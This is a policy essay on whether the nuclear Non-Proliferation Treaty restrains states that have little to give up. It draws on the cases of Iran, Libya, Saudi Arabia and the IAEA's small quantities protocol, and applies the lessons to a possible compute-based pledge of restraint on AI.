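Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), agree with Fuhrmann and Lupu that the system built around the treaty substantially reduced proliferation, but they mostly credit American and Soviet pressure for holding back the difficult cases. Their theory combines two older views of the treaty, as a grand bargain in which states willingly give up the bomb because they prefer a world with few nuclear powers, and as a cartel that the nuclear powers run to keep competitors out.

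Coe and Vaynman argue that neither view is enough by itself, using a game-theoretic model (a mathematical account of how each side acts given what it expects of the others). A few states want the bomb whatever everyone else does, and only coercion will stop them. Coercion takes a lot of resources, and the superpowers can sustain it only if the great majority of states comply without being forced. The superpowers also have to act together. If Washington held back its allies while Moscow let its own go ahead, the United States would bear the burden of restraint while the Soviet Union benefited.

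On this account, the two governments were willing to cooperate because they had seen what happened when their allies got the bomb. France became a more awkward member of NATO, and China broke with Moscow. Coe and Vaynman support the theory with documents from the treaty's negotiation and data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply.

There is plenty of evidence for the pressure itself. Bell (2023) writes that, according to historical research, the United States coerced or persuaded places including West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan to give up their nuclear programmes, and adds that it also talked reluctant states into signing the NPT. Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, describes a mixture of threats and bribes in which states that find compliance burdensome need separate deals in addition to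 the treaty, whose general terms are enough only for states that find compliance easy.

American pressure on allies makes Fuhrmann and Lupu's figures harder to interpret. Washington might tell an ally to sign the treaty and separately threaten to withdraw American troops if it builds a bomb. If the ally signs and drops its programme, it appears in the data as a member that did not pursue weapons, even though the threat would have worked just as well without a signature. Alternatively, the treaty may have made such threats easier by giving the superpowers a standard demand and inspectors to check compliance. In that case, part of the effect of the pressure should be credited to the treaty. Comparing the average rates of weapons pursuit among members and non-members cannot distinguish between these two possibilities.

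Historians have doubts about parts of the theory. In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald 2017), Leopoldo Nuti objects that the Soviet Union worried far more about Germany than about China, and that the superpowers turned to non-proliferation because each had become able to destroy the other. Julia Macdonald finds the argument convincing for the Cold War but asks what would happen if the United States could no longer bear the cost or if China declined to share it. Bressler argues that something besides collusion between Washington and Moscow must have drawn states in, since France, China, Argentina and Brazil all joined after the Cold War.

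The next few years may provide a better test of Coe and Vaynman's account. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* argues that rivalry among the United States, China and Russia is eroding the cooperation that sustained the system. If members start to leave the treaty or cheat as joint pressure fades, Coe and Vaynman's account will look stronger. If members keep complying, the treaty itself may restrain them more than the model allows.

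### What an average hides about uninterested states

Fuhrmann and Lupu's result may not apply to every member. If it did, the treaty would be keeping roughly ten of the 186 member countries from pursuing nuclear weapons in any given year, since the gap between their two rates is about 5.5 percentage points.

That calculation assumes that the treaty affects all members alike, which it almost certainly doesn't. Suppose that only one in ten of the countries behind the averages would ever consider a bomb. That tenth would then account for all the pursuit, and would be pursuing weapons in about 66 per cent of years outside the treaty and 11 per cent inside. The averages would be the same, but the treaty would have a large effect on a few countries and none on the rest.

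The matching method also works only where a member has a close counterpart outside the treaty. Countries that were almost certain to join have few such counterparts, and by the 1990s few ordinary small states remained outside. The study therefore has the least evidence about the countries that most resemble today's non-frontier states in AI. Its average does not show that a promise restrained a state with no interest in the bomb, and by definition a promise could not restrain such a state while it remained uninterested.

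An uninterested state's signature might still have affected other countries. If Coe and Vaynman are right, the majority's willingness to forgo the bomb made it feasible for the superpowers to coerce the few states that wanted one. But the superpowers benefited mostly because the majority did not try to build a bomb, and those states might have held back without signing. The signature adds something if it reassures neighbours that would otherwise feel forced to build a bomb, but nobody has a good estimate of how many such neighbours there are.

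A state's lack of interest in the bomb may also not last. Herzog (2025), in *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties*, argues that every state makes a sacrifice by giving up nuclear weapons, because none can know what threats it will face decades later. Some members are now reconsidering. Arms Control Association's *In 2026, a Growing Risk of Nuclear Proliferation* predicts that more countries will move closer to a weapon as the technical barriers fall and governments argue again about whether they need a deterrent. Members whose rulers or prospects changed after they joined, such as Iran, Libya and Saudi Arabia, are therefore better evidence of whether easy promises restrain states than an average over the members whose circumstances stayed the same.

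## Iran, Libya and Saudi Arabia: when a member's prospects change

Iran signed the NPT on 1 July 1968, the day it opened for signature, and ratified it in February 1970. Its ruler at the time, Shah Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, was an ally of the United States. An American programme had helped Iran start nuclear work in the 1950s, according to CND's *Nuclear implications of the Israel-Iran conflict*, a briefing from a British campaign against nuclear weapons. In 1970 Iran had one small American research reactor and no way of making material for a bomb, so the shah gave up almost nothing by promising not to build one. In 1979 a revolution replaced him with an Islamic republic that saw the United States as an enemy. The new rulers inherited the promise and have never withdrawn it.

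Iran is a good place to look for evidence that early promises bind later governments. The government that signed the treaty had little to give up, and its successor had different enemies and eventually far more technology. Iran looks like a regretful state, one that joins under one set of leaders and comes to want a bomb under another, although its government has always denied wanting one.

### What the shah's promise did to his successors

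The revolutionaries at first neglected the shah's nuclear plans but revived them during the war with Iraq in the 1980s. In 1987 Iran bought drawings and parts for centrifuges from the black-market network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer. Centrifuges are fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, meaning they raise the share of its atoms that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors need a share of less than 5 per cent, and a bomb usually needs about 90. Iran declared neither the purchase nor the coordinated effort on weapons design that the IAEA later concluded it had run until the end of 2003.

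Inspectors had help uncovering the programme. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group announced that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. The shah's treaty promise mattered from then on because it gave outsiders a procedure to follow. *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?*, a paper published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes that procedure in general terms. Each non-nuclear member turns its treaty promise into detailed duties by signing a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. If the IAEA finds a breach, it reports the state to the UN Security Council. The IAEA has no enforcement power, as *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?* stresses, so any punishment is up to the Council and its members.

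Iran's safeguards agreement dated from 1974, when the shah was still in power. Under it, the IAEA could ask to see Natanz, and Iran was already obliged to let inspectors in. They arrived in February 2003.

The agreement also made some of the secret work a violation. The rules Iran had accepted required it to give details of a new plant only six months before putting nuclear material into it, so it could argue that it had been free to build Natanz without telling anyone. But the inspectors found that Iran had imported uranium from China in 1991 without reporting it and had used some of it to test centrifuges, which was plainly a breach. According to CSIS, Paula DeSutter, who was in charge of verification at the US State Department, said that the outside world had known little about the programme until its exposure and the detailed IAEA reports that followed.

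In September 2005 the IAEA's 35-country board of governors found Iran in non-compliance, and in February 2006 it reported the case to the Security Council. The Council ordered Iran to stop certain nuclear activities and cooperate with the inspectors. When Iran refused, the Council imposed sanctions in a series of resolutions (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). The 2015 nuclear deal strictly limited Iran's enrichment and suspended those sanctions. They came back in 2025, seven years after the United States left the deal.

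Israel never joined the treaty, so its nuclear work at Dimona didn't break a treaty promise. No international inspector has a right to enter the plant, and the Security Council has never imposed sanctions over it. The United States would probably have put pressure on Iran with or without a treaty. But Russia and China also voted for the first UN sanctions in December 2006, and they would have been very unlikely to do so against a country that had broken no rule. Iran's promise didn't stop it from starting secret work, but probably led more countries to join in punishing it once the work came to light.

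### Libya and Iraq

Libya is a less clean test of whether a promise outlives the government that made it, because the leader who broke the promise had earlier confirmed it. King Idris's government signed the treaty in July 1968. Muammar Gaddafi, an army officer, overthrew the king in September 1969, and his government ratified the treaty in May 1975, when Libya had plenty of oil money but hardly any nuclear technology.

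In the second half of the 1990s Libya began buying from the Khan network. It obtained centrifuges, uranium and drawings of a bomb, and ordered parts for thousands more machines. IAEA inspectors visited Libya's declared research centre throughout this period but missed the programme, which Western intelligence agencies detected. In October 2003, while Libya was in secret talks with Britain and the United States, the authorities diverted a Tripoli-bound ship carrying centrifuge parts. Gaddafi's government renounced the programme that December.

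The IAEA helped mainly afterwards, by checking that Libya was complying with the treaty. In March 2004 its board found that Libya had been in breach, but reported this to the Security Council for information only, because Libya was already cooperating. Pressure, intelligence work and Gaddafi's wish to escape sanctions explain most of the reversal. The treaty made the reversal easier to carry out, since it already defined what Libya had to declare and provided inspectors who did not work for Washington. As CSIS argues, the IAEA can do this kind of work largely because nearly every country belongs to the treaty.

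The duty to accept inspectors achieved very little in Iraq before 1991. Iraq had ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and let inspectors in regularly, but they concentrated on whether its declarations were correct and did not check whether they were complete. At Tuwaitha, the country's main nuclear research centre, inspectors examined the declared material while scientists worked on the bomb programme in other buildings on the same site. Until the IAEA widened its checks after the 1991 Gulf War, a government could meet its inspection duties while breaking its promise not to build nuclear weapons.

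### Iran after the strikes of 2025 and 2026

The treaty's procedure started again in 2025, with a very different result. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*). Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed those at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan.

Iran's government claims that an IAEA report on its nuclear programme was politically motivated and gave Israel and the United States an impetus to attack, according to RUSI's *Implications of Strikes on Iran's Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility*. After the attacks, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA and passed a law setting conditions for resuming it, including assurances about the safety of its nuclear sites and scientists. RUSI notes that it is unclear who is supposed to give those assurances. The IAEA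 can't, because it has no control over any state's military.

A much longer war began on 28 February 2026. Israel and the United States said they wanted to change Iran's regime and hit its nuclear and missile programmes, according to Commons Library's *Israel/US-Iran conflict 2026* (2026). A conditional ceasefire followed on 8 April, and in June the two governments signed a memorandum. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, expected inspections to follow, but Xinhua's *IAEA head says "initial exchange" held with Iran over nuclear inspections* (2026) reported a senior Iranian diplomat as saying that Iran had no plan to open the bombed sites before a final deal. Fighting resumed in July.

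As a result, the IAEA has lost track of Iran's most highly enriched uranium. In April VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna, wrote that nobody outside Iran knew the location or condition of more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. This stockpile contains about 240 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs. By the IAEA's measure of 25 kilograms per weapon, that would be enough for about nine weapons if Iran could recover the uranium and enrich it further. VCDNP also warned that the war might have made Iran's leaders more determined to get a bomb in the long run.

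The board kept following the treaty's procedure. In June 2026 it demanded access and an account of the uranium but did not involve the Security Council, according to Ynetnews' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026). On 9 September it voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Council. Iran's ambassador replied that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". Russia and China voted against the resolution, and since both can veto Council action, the Arms Control Association thinks such action is unlikely. A similar report in 2006 had led to sanctions. Iran's legal duties were much the same in 2026, but the great powers no longer agreed on how to respond to a breach. That fits Coe and Vaynman's argument that the hard cases depend on joint pressure from the strongest states.

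The treaty's members met in New York in April and May 2026 to review it, but could not agree on what to say about Iran. The final draft included the sentence "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports, citing diplomats, that Iran rejected this language and objected that the text no longer condemned the attacks on its inspected facilities. The draft's sentence about Iran resembles what the shah promised, but "never" goes further, because the treaty allows its members to leave.

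Iran's parliament has been preparing to use that right. A member introduced a bill requiring withdrawal a few weeks before the New York conference (Flatoff, *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT*, 2026). By September other lawmakers wanted to speed it up, and many argued that staying in would "bring nothing but losses" (John, *Iran considers exiting Non-Proliferation Treaty*, 2026). On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that appoints the supreme leader, called a review of membership an "unavoidable necessity". Iran's National Security Council would make the decision, and the supreme leader would have the final say (Naharnet, *Clerics say Iran should consider withdrawal from nuclear treaty*, 2026).

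Iran's leaders had not decided by 23 November whether to leave the treaty. That day the chairman of parliament's national security committee said that the withdrawal bills were ready and needed only the leadership's decision, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Парламент Ирана готов в экстренном порядке принять закон о выходе из договора* (2026). The foreign ministry's spokesman said that the treaty still applied to Iran as long as it remained a member. A week earlier, the ministry had said that it would not admit inspectors to nuclear sites while the war continued.

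Fifty-six years after the shah ratified the treaty, a hostile successor government still publicly accepts that his promise applies to it, but refuses the inspections that would show whether it is complying. Withdrawal might well bring more air strikes, so a government that secretly wanted a bomb could have good reasons to stay in. Iran's continued membership is therefore poor evidence of restraint, although its politicians' efforts to leave suggest that they find the promise a real burden.

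The strikes also weaken the case for asking states to pledge restraint early. Iran's pledge exposed it to inspections and sanctions, and then two nuclear-armed states bombed facilities under IAEA safeguards. Iran's breaches did much to cause this, and a country with nothing to hide would face much less danger. Still, a cautious government could conclude that accepting inspectors creates a record others can use against it and brings no protection in return.

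### Saudi Arabia and the small quantities protocol

Saudi Arabia joined the NPT in 1988 with almost nothing to inspect. It had no nuclear reactor and no known plan to build a weapon. Its safeguards agreement came into force only in 2009, long after the treaty's deadline. Even then, a small quantities protocol suspended most of its provisions.

The IAEA devised this protocol in 1974 to spare countries with little or no nuclear material unnecessary paperwork. According to IAEA guidance, more than 100 of the treaty's non-nuclear members, over half of them, have concluded one. A country qualifies if its nuclear material stays below certain limits, such as one kilogram of plutonium or ten tonnes of natural uranium, and it meets a further condition about nuclear facilities, such as reactors and enrichment plants.

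The original protocol suspended both the country's duty to submit a first report on its nuclear material and the IAEA's right to carry out the inspections that could have confirmed the report. *How States Benefit from Amending or Rescinding Small Quantities Protocols* (Mayhew and Pirnavskaia, 2022) points out that the IAEA therefore had no means of checking whether a country qualified. It took the country's word unless it had information to the contrary.

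In September 2005 the IAEA's board decided that the protocol was a weakness in the system and changed the standard text. The main differences are as follows, drawing on IAEA's *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006):

| | Original text (1974) | Revised text (2005) |
|---|---|---|
| Condition about facilities | No nuclear material in a facility | No facility, existing or planned |
| First report on nuclear material | Not due | Due |
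| Inspections | None in practice | The IAEA can check the first report and make special inspections, but routine inspections stay suspended |
| Notice of a new facility | Six months before nuclear material goes in | As soon as the government decides to build |
| Full safeguards start when | Material exceeds the limits or enters a facility | Material exceeds the limits or the government decides to build a facility |

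The last row matters most for a country whose prospects are changing. Under the original text, a government could design and build a reactor while most safeguards remained suspended, as long as it gave notice six months before loading the fuel. Under the revised text, full safeguards start when the government decides to build, which is usually years earlier.

But the board could not impose the new text on countries that already had the old one. It could only stop approving protocols on the old terms and ask those countries to change theirs. Seventy-six countries had protocols in force at the time, according to the Arms Control Association. Saudi Arabia had signed its protocol in June 2005, three months before the change, so it got the original version.

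In 2018 Saudi Arabia began building its first reactor, a small research reactor in Riyadh. The revised protocol would have brought in full safeguards by then, but under the original one they were still suspended in September 2023, when the reactor was almost complete. Putting nuclear material into the reactor would have ended the exemption, according to Al Arabiya's *Saudi Arabia says it plans tougher IAEA checks on its nuclear activities* (2023).

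The kingdom gave up the exemption before that happened. Its energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, told the IAEA's annual conference in September 2023 that it had decided to rescind the protocol and apply its safeguards agreement in full. In the same statement, he repeated the kingdom's plan for a nuclear power plant, World Nuclear News reported in *Saudi Arabia reiterates plans for nuclear energy*. The kingdom made the formal request in July 2024, and the prince said he expected the protocol to end by that December, according to Asharq Al-Awsat.

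The approaching start of the reactor is one explanation for the timing, and diplomacy may be another. The Washington Institute's *Saudi Arabia Signals It Will Accept Stricter Nuclear Inspections* read the announcement as a concession in talks on establishing normal relations with Israel. The two explanations are compatible, because the exemption was about to expire anyway and Saudi Arabia would lose little by offering to give it up.

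The kingdom's acceptance of inspections was limited. Simon Henderson, an analyst at the Washington Institute, noted that the minister had not mentioned the Additional Protocol. A country can refuse the protocol no matter how much nuclear material it has or what it builds. According to VOA, Saudi Arabia would eventually like to move from a small research reactor to an enrichment plant. It could do so and still refuse the protocol's inspections, which are best suited to finding a second, hidden plant.

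Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman has also said for years that Saudi Arabia will develop nuclear weapons if Iran does, VOA reports. He said so on American television in 2018, and again in September 2023, days before his energy minister promised tighter inspections. The NPT has no exception for countries whose neighbours get the bomb, so Saudi Arabia would have to withdraw or cheat. Its withdrawal from the Moon Agreement shows that it is willing to leave a treaty. Alistair Burnett of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons told RTÉ News in 2025 that Saudi Arabia might follow Iran out of the NPT.

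The crown prince may have been exaggerating to get the United States to take a harder line on Iran. If he meant it, Saudi restraint depends much more on Iran's actions than on the treaty Saudi Arabia signed in 1988. That would give some support to the idea that pledges can reassure neighbours only when somebody can check them. Iran has been a member of the treaty since 1970, and its signature alone has not reassured Riyadh.

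### Checks that tighten with capability

Saudi Arabia's path suggests how to make an easy promise more useful. A country with no capability accepts light checks and agrees that stricter ones will begin when it reaches a defined point. Nobody then has to negotiate a new treaty once the country has a reactor to protect. Other states don't have to waste inspectors on countries with nothing to inspect, and the country probably finds the terms easier to accept at the start because the strict checks are a remote possibility.

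The small quantities protocol shows how such an arrangement can go wrong. Its original trigger came too late, when a facility was ready for its fuel. The trigger also depended on the country's own report, and for decades the IAEA had no right to check whether a country had quietly passed the limit. Fixing these mistakes has been very slow because each country had to agree to the new terms. In 2024, 19 years after the revision, the IAEA still could not draw a conclusion about compliance in 15 countries with protocols based on the original text, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

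A restraint pledge on AI could use the same idea. A government with no large data centres might only have to file a short annual report, which would suit the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Once a government approved a data centre above an agreed size, it would have to register the chips and admit inspectors, and these requirements would apply to Malaysia immediately.

Inspectors should probably gain access when a large data centre gets its building permit or grid connection, not when a training run starts. A run the size of Grok 4's could be over before they had agreed on the terms of their first visit. A large data centre takes longer to build than a run takes to finish, and it is much harder to hide. The agreement should also let members update the size limit for everyone at once, because the IAEA's experience suggests that asking each country separately to accept a change could take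 decades.

The trigger would be easier to avoid with chips than with reactors. A country that wants plutonium normally needs a reactor on its own soil, but a government that wants to train a model can rent computing power abroad without approving any building at home. The pledge would therefore have to cover rented computing as well, and inspectors would depend on the country that hosts the chips to report who was using them.

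## What non-nuclear states received in return

The NPT required non-nuclear members to renounce the bomb and accept inspections. In return, Article IV recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members that have the technology to share it, with particular attention to developing countries. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament, a duty that falls mainly on the five nuclear-weapon states because the others have no warheads to give up. Members also gained some assurance that their neighbours had promised to renounce the bomb too.

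A state with no interest in nuclear weapons gave up very little in what diplomats often call a bargain. Any benefits it received were a return for signing only to the extent that it would not have received them outside the treaty.

A state could benefit from its neighbours' promises without signing the NPT itself. Israel has never joined, but it is safer because Egypt and Saudi Arabia have. A state gained reassurance by signing only if a rival would not have signed otherwise. Argentina and Brazil, both with ambitious nuclear programmes, made this kind of exchange explicit in 1991, years before either joined the NPT, by setting up a joint agency to inspect each other's plants. The Democratic Republic of the Congo had no such rival, so it did not gain reassurance this way.

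Article IV mattered most to countries that wanted to buy reactors. Since 1992 the main exporters have generally refused to sell them to a non-nuclear state unless it accepts IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material, which in practice has usually meant joining the treaty. In 2008 they made an exception for India, which was outside the treaty. Most members were not trying to buy a power reactor. Only 31 countries had working ones in June 2025, according to Grossi's *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*. Most of the others have mainly received aid under Article IV.

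### Aid from the IAEA

The IAEA's technical cooperation programme sends experts and equipment to member countries, most of them developing, and trains their scientists. In 2024 it had €135.4 million and supported 151 countries and territories, an average of about €900,000 each, according to the IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Report for 2024* (2025). Roughly half the spending went on health, nutrition, food and farming, and only 5 per cent on energy. The IAEA has, for example, supplied radiotherapy machines to Kenya, Malawi and Niger and helped to develop a quick test for a fungal disease of bananas. The Democratic Republic of the Congo paid €50,000 into the programme's main fund in 2024 and received national projects worth about €455,000.

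These sums do not look like compensation for giving up the bomb. Germany and Japan could each have built one, yet in 2024 Germany paid €5.6 million into the fund, Japan paid €7.4 million, and neither received any projects. The five nuclear-weapon states supplied about €47 million of the €91 million that members paid in, so almost half of the supposed compensation came from other countries, nearly all of them non-nuclear.

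Countries can also get the aid without joining the NPT, because the programme serves members of the IAEA, which was founded in 1957, 11 years before the treaty. Recipients must use the help for peaceful purposes, but they don't have to renounce nuclear weapons. Nuclear-armed Pakistan received €1.27 million for national projects in 2024, more than any other country in Asia and the Pacific except Jordan. Israel received about €200,000. India had only a small share in regional projects and paid in far more than it got back.

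American officials have nonetheless presented the aid as a benefit that developing countries receive from the non-proliferation regime, as Ford (2018), a US assistant secretary of state, did in the speech *Nuclear Technical Cooperation*. In June 2026 the G-77 (2026), the main bloc of developing countries, told the IAEA's board that it opposed "any form of conditionality" on the aid. At the same meeting the EU (2026), whose governments and Commission had contributed more than €26 million in 2025, supported a "non-discriminatory" programme. *Agenda item 3* (Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, 2026) favours the countries with the greatest development needs, a criterion unrelated to weapons.

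Aid can still be withheld as a sanction. In 2007 the IAEA froze some of its projects in Iran after the Security Council restricted technical help to the country. Other projects continued, and in 2024 Iran received national projects worth about €460,000.

If a government would get the same cancer clinic whether or not it signed the NPT, the clinic is not something it received in return for signing. The treaty may have made the IAEA's technical cooperation programme bigger, because some donors probably give more in the belief that aid keeps developing countries loyal to the NPT. In that case, the treaty's members as a group do get something for their promises. The amount is hard to measure but unlikely to be large. Technical cooperation made up 17 per cent of the IAEA's planned resources for 2025. The IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Fund Allocation for 2025* (2024) set that year's target for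 the programme's main fund at €98 million. IAEA members paid 99.6 per cent of the target, but the G-77 complained that total new money for the programme had fallen and was not keeping up with the number of recipients.

### Did the aid help some states towards a bomb?

Supporters of technical cooperation expect it to discourage proliferation by satisfying countries' demand for nuclear technology. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow 2014) tests the opposite idea, that some kinds of aid make a weapons programme cheaper and therefore more tempting. It uses a data set of IAEA projects since 1972 to see whether recipient countries were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

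Brown and Kaplow separated help with the nuclear fuel cycle, the chain of steps from mining uranium to handling used fuel, from other kinds of aid. Engineers who learn to process uranium gain skills that a weapons programme needs, which is mostly not true of technicians who learn to run a radiotherapy machine. Fuel-cycle aid was a statistically significant factor in decisions to seek nuclear weapons, and Brown and Kaplow judged the effect large enough to matter in practice.

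Aid from one government to another may carry a similar risk. Gartzke and Kroenig (2014), in *Nuclear Posture, Nonproliferation Policy, and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, cite Fuhrmann's argument that agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation can make proliferation more likely. His 2009 article drew on more than 2,000 such agreements, signed between 1950 and 2000. Fuhrmann is also one of the two scholars who linked NPT membership with less pursuit of nuclear weapons. The findings can both be true, because the treaty may discourage a government from seeking a bomb while the help that comes with it makes one easier to build.

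But governments choose which aid to request, so causation may run the other way. A government that has secretly decided to build a bomb has good reason to ask for help with the fuel cycle, because the request looks civilian. The aid would then result from the decision, and refusing it would slow the programme without removing the motive. There are also very few cases, since several of the roughly 17 weapons programmes that Bleek counted began before 1972.

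Other scholars doubt that civilian help is dangerous in general. Hymans (2011) argues that it may often hamper a developing country's capacity to build weapons. This could happen if, for instance, physicists who train abroad decide to stay there. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) gives much of the credit to governments that feared the spread of civilian nuclear power from the beginning and took steps to keep it from leading to bombs, which made their fear partly a "self-defeating prophecy". This would be compatible with Brown and Kaplow's result if the precautions worked in most countries and failed in a few.

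The objections leave Brown and Kaplow's result uncertain, but the IAEA could act on it at little cost. Gartzke and Kroenig suggest that the agency might change or scale back its fuel-cycle projects. These most likely fall under energy projects, which cost about €7 million in total in 2024, so the IAEA could drop the riskiest ones and keep nearly all its aid. The risk comes from rewarding a state with the technology it has promised not to misuse, and a sponsor that gave chips in return for an AI pledge might face the same problem.

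### Nuclear-weapon-free zones

Many non-nuclear states have also wanted a promise that nobody will use nuclear weapons against them, which the IAEA cannot provide. They have sought this promise partly through nuclear-weapon-free zones, in which the countries of a region agree to keep nuclear weapons off their territory, including those of an ally. Latin America and the Caribbean created the first zone in an inhabited region with a treaty signed in 1967. The South Pacific, Southeast Asia, Africa and Central Asia followed.

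The nuclear powers sign protocols, short agreements attached to each of these treaties, rather than joining as members of the zone. In the most important protocol, a nuclear power promises not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against members of the zone. Diplomats call this a *negative security assurance* because the power promises only to refrain from an attack, not to defend anyone. CIMSEC's *Containing the Bomb* describes two further protocols to the African treaty. One bans nuclear tests in the zone, and the other is for France and Spain, which have territories there.

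A nuclear power can sign a zone's protocol and still limit what it promises. All five nuclear-weapon states signed the protocol against using nuclear weapons on members of the African zone, but the United States kept the option of a nuclear response if a member attacked it with chemical or biological weapons. It signed in 1996, and 25 years later the Senate had not approved ratification. In Southeast Asia, none of the five signed the protocol in its first 25 years. Open Nuclear Network's *The Geography of Nuclear Restraint in a Fragmenting Order* (2026) concludes that the zones have been durable, but lists unresolved questions about the protocols among their problems.

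In *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, Fuhrmann and Li (2008) studied which of the 109 states eligible to join a zone ratified the zone treaties, and why. They used event history analysis, which estimates how likely a country is to ratify at a given moment if it has not already, and which characteristics raise or lower that chance.

Countries that could expect future conflict with a nuclear power were more likely to ratify a zone treaty. Countries that had been involved in military conflict, or had resources useful for a nuclear programme, were less likely to. The zones therefore seem to have screened out many of the states with the strongest reasons to want a bomb or the best means of making one. But some of the states that joined apparently wanted protection against a nuclear power and saw the treaty as a way to get it, so they received the assurance in exchange for joining.

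Fuhrmann and Li found only limited support for the view that states join out of principle or for reputation. This counts against the hope that each new signature will make refusal more embarrassing for the remaining states. Embarrassment might, however, affect a state differently if it had already started a weapons programme.

The assurance itself may mean little. Britain can easily promise never to use nuclear weapons against Fiji or Paraguay. Such a promise matters most to a country in a serious dispute with a nuclear power, and Ukraine's experience is discouraging. In December 1994 Ukraine joined the NPT and agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its soil, while Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders and not to attack it. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and began a full-scale invasion in 2022.

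A promise to defend a country seems to be worth more. Gartzke and Kroenig report a study by Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber in which states with a guarantee from a nuclear-armed protector were less likely to explore, pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. But nuclear powers give such guarantees to allies they are prepared to fight for, and most states with no interest in the bomb have little chance of getting a guarantee.

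### Disarmament and the 1995 extension

The promise to disarm is harder to use as a reward for joining the NPT than aid is, because cuts to the nuclear powers' arsenals make every country safer, whether or not it has signed. Article VI also sets no deadline for disarmament. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) cites a 1996 opinion in which the International Court of Justice found that states must complete disarmament negotiations as well as hold them, but the court set no date for doing so.

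The nuclear powers have cut the world's stockpile from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000 now. Most of the reduction followed the end of the Cold War and agreements between Washington and Moscow, so it is hard to tell how much Article VI contributed.

When the treaty's original term ended in 1995, non-nuclear members could have pressed for more by holding out for a limited extension and making the next one depend on progress towards disarmament. Instead they accepted an indefinite extension in return for political commitments, including completing a treaty to ban all nuclear tests and working towards a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

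Both commitments have since become grievances. Governments finished the test ban treaty in 1996, but Kimball (2026) notes in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that it cannot take effect until nine more states ratify it, including the United States, China and Russia. The Middle East still has no zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and Flatoff and Kimball recall that the United States blocked agreement at the 2015 NPT review conference over a proposal for talks on creating one. By then the non-nuclear states had given up their strongest means of pressure, the threat to let the NPT expire, in exchange for promises they could not enforce.

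### The 2026 Review Conference

The NPT's members meet roughly every five years to review the treaty and try to agree on a final text by consensus. They failed to agree in 2015, 2022 and May 2026. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine. In 2026 the immediate obstacle was a dispute between the United States and Iran over a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons.

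The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, said there were difficulties with more than one section but called that sentence "a very important reason" for the impasse. He never put the draft forward for adoption. The American delegate said afterwards that the United States had been ready to accept it, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

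The complaint about disarmament is much older. The nuclear powers responded to it by weakening the text, though the complaint did not cause the text to fail. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five worked together to remove passages that would have committed them to specific steps. The draft shrank from 13 pages to eight, partly because of these cuts and partly because Viet was removing other disputed material.

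The final draft dropped passages that called for a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, and that dealt with promises not to use nuclear weapons first. It also dropped stronger wording on legally binding security assurances, which members of the nuclear-weapon-free zones had wanted for decades, and the principle that "indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession", which was meant to stop the nuclear powers from treating the 1995 decision as permission to keep their weapons for ever. The draft asked the nuclear powers only for "constructive dialogue", which might help future arms control talks.

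The nuclear powers had little else to offer. New START had expired in February, and Kimball notes that the two largest arsenals had no agreed limits for the first time since 1972. The non-nuclear majority did win one argument, keeping support for the test ban treaty in the draft despite American opposition.

The other members would probably have accepted this weak text if the United States and Iran had settled their dispute. Ireland, speaking for a group that also includes Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, said that many non-nuclear states had shown considerable flexibility and that it would have expected more from the nuclear powers. Non-nuclear states seem to have been willing to settle for very little, so the failure in 2026 is poor evidence that they are ready to block the treaty's business over disarmament.

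Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the nuclear powers after the conference that they were wrong to assume other states would keep their side of the treaty if the nuclear powers did not keep Article VI. So far nearly all the other states have kept their side. North Korea is the only member to announce its withdrawal, and Iran's threats to leave are more a response to air strikes than to the size of the American arsenal. A government that never wanted a bomb would gain little by leaving in protest, and it might make its neighbours suspicious.

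Some non-nuclear states negotiated a new agreement, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which the nuclear powers have refused to join. According to ICAN, the lack of progress on disarmament was a major motive.

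## The nuclear ban treaty and the coal alliance: coalitions of states with little to give up

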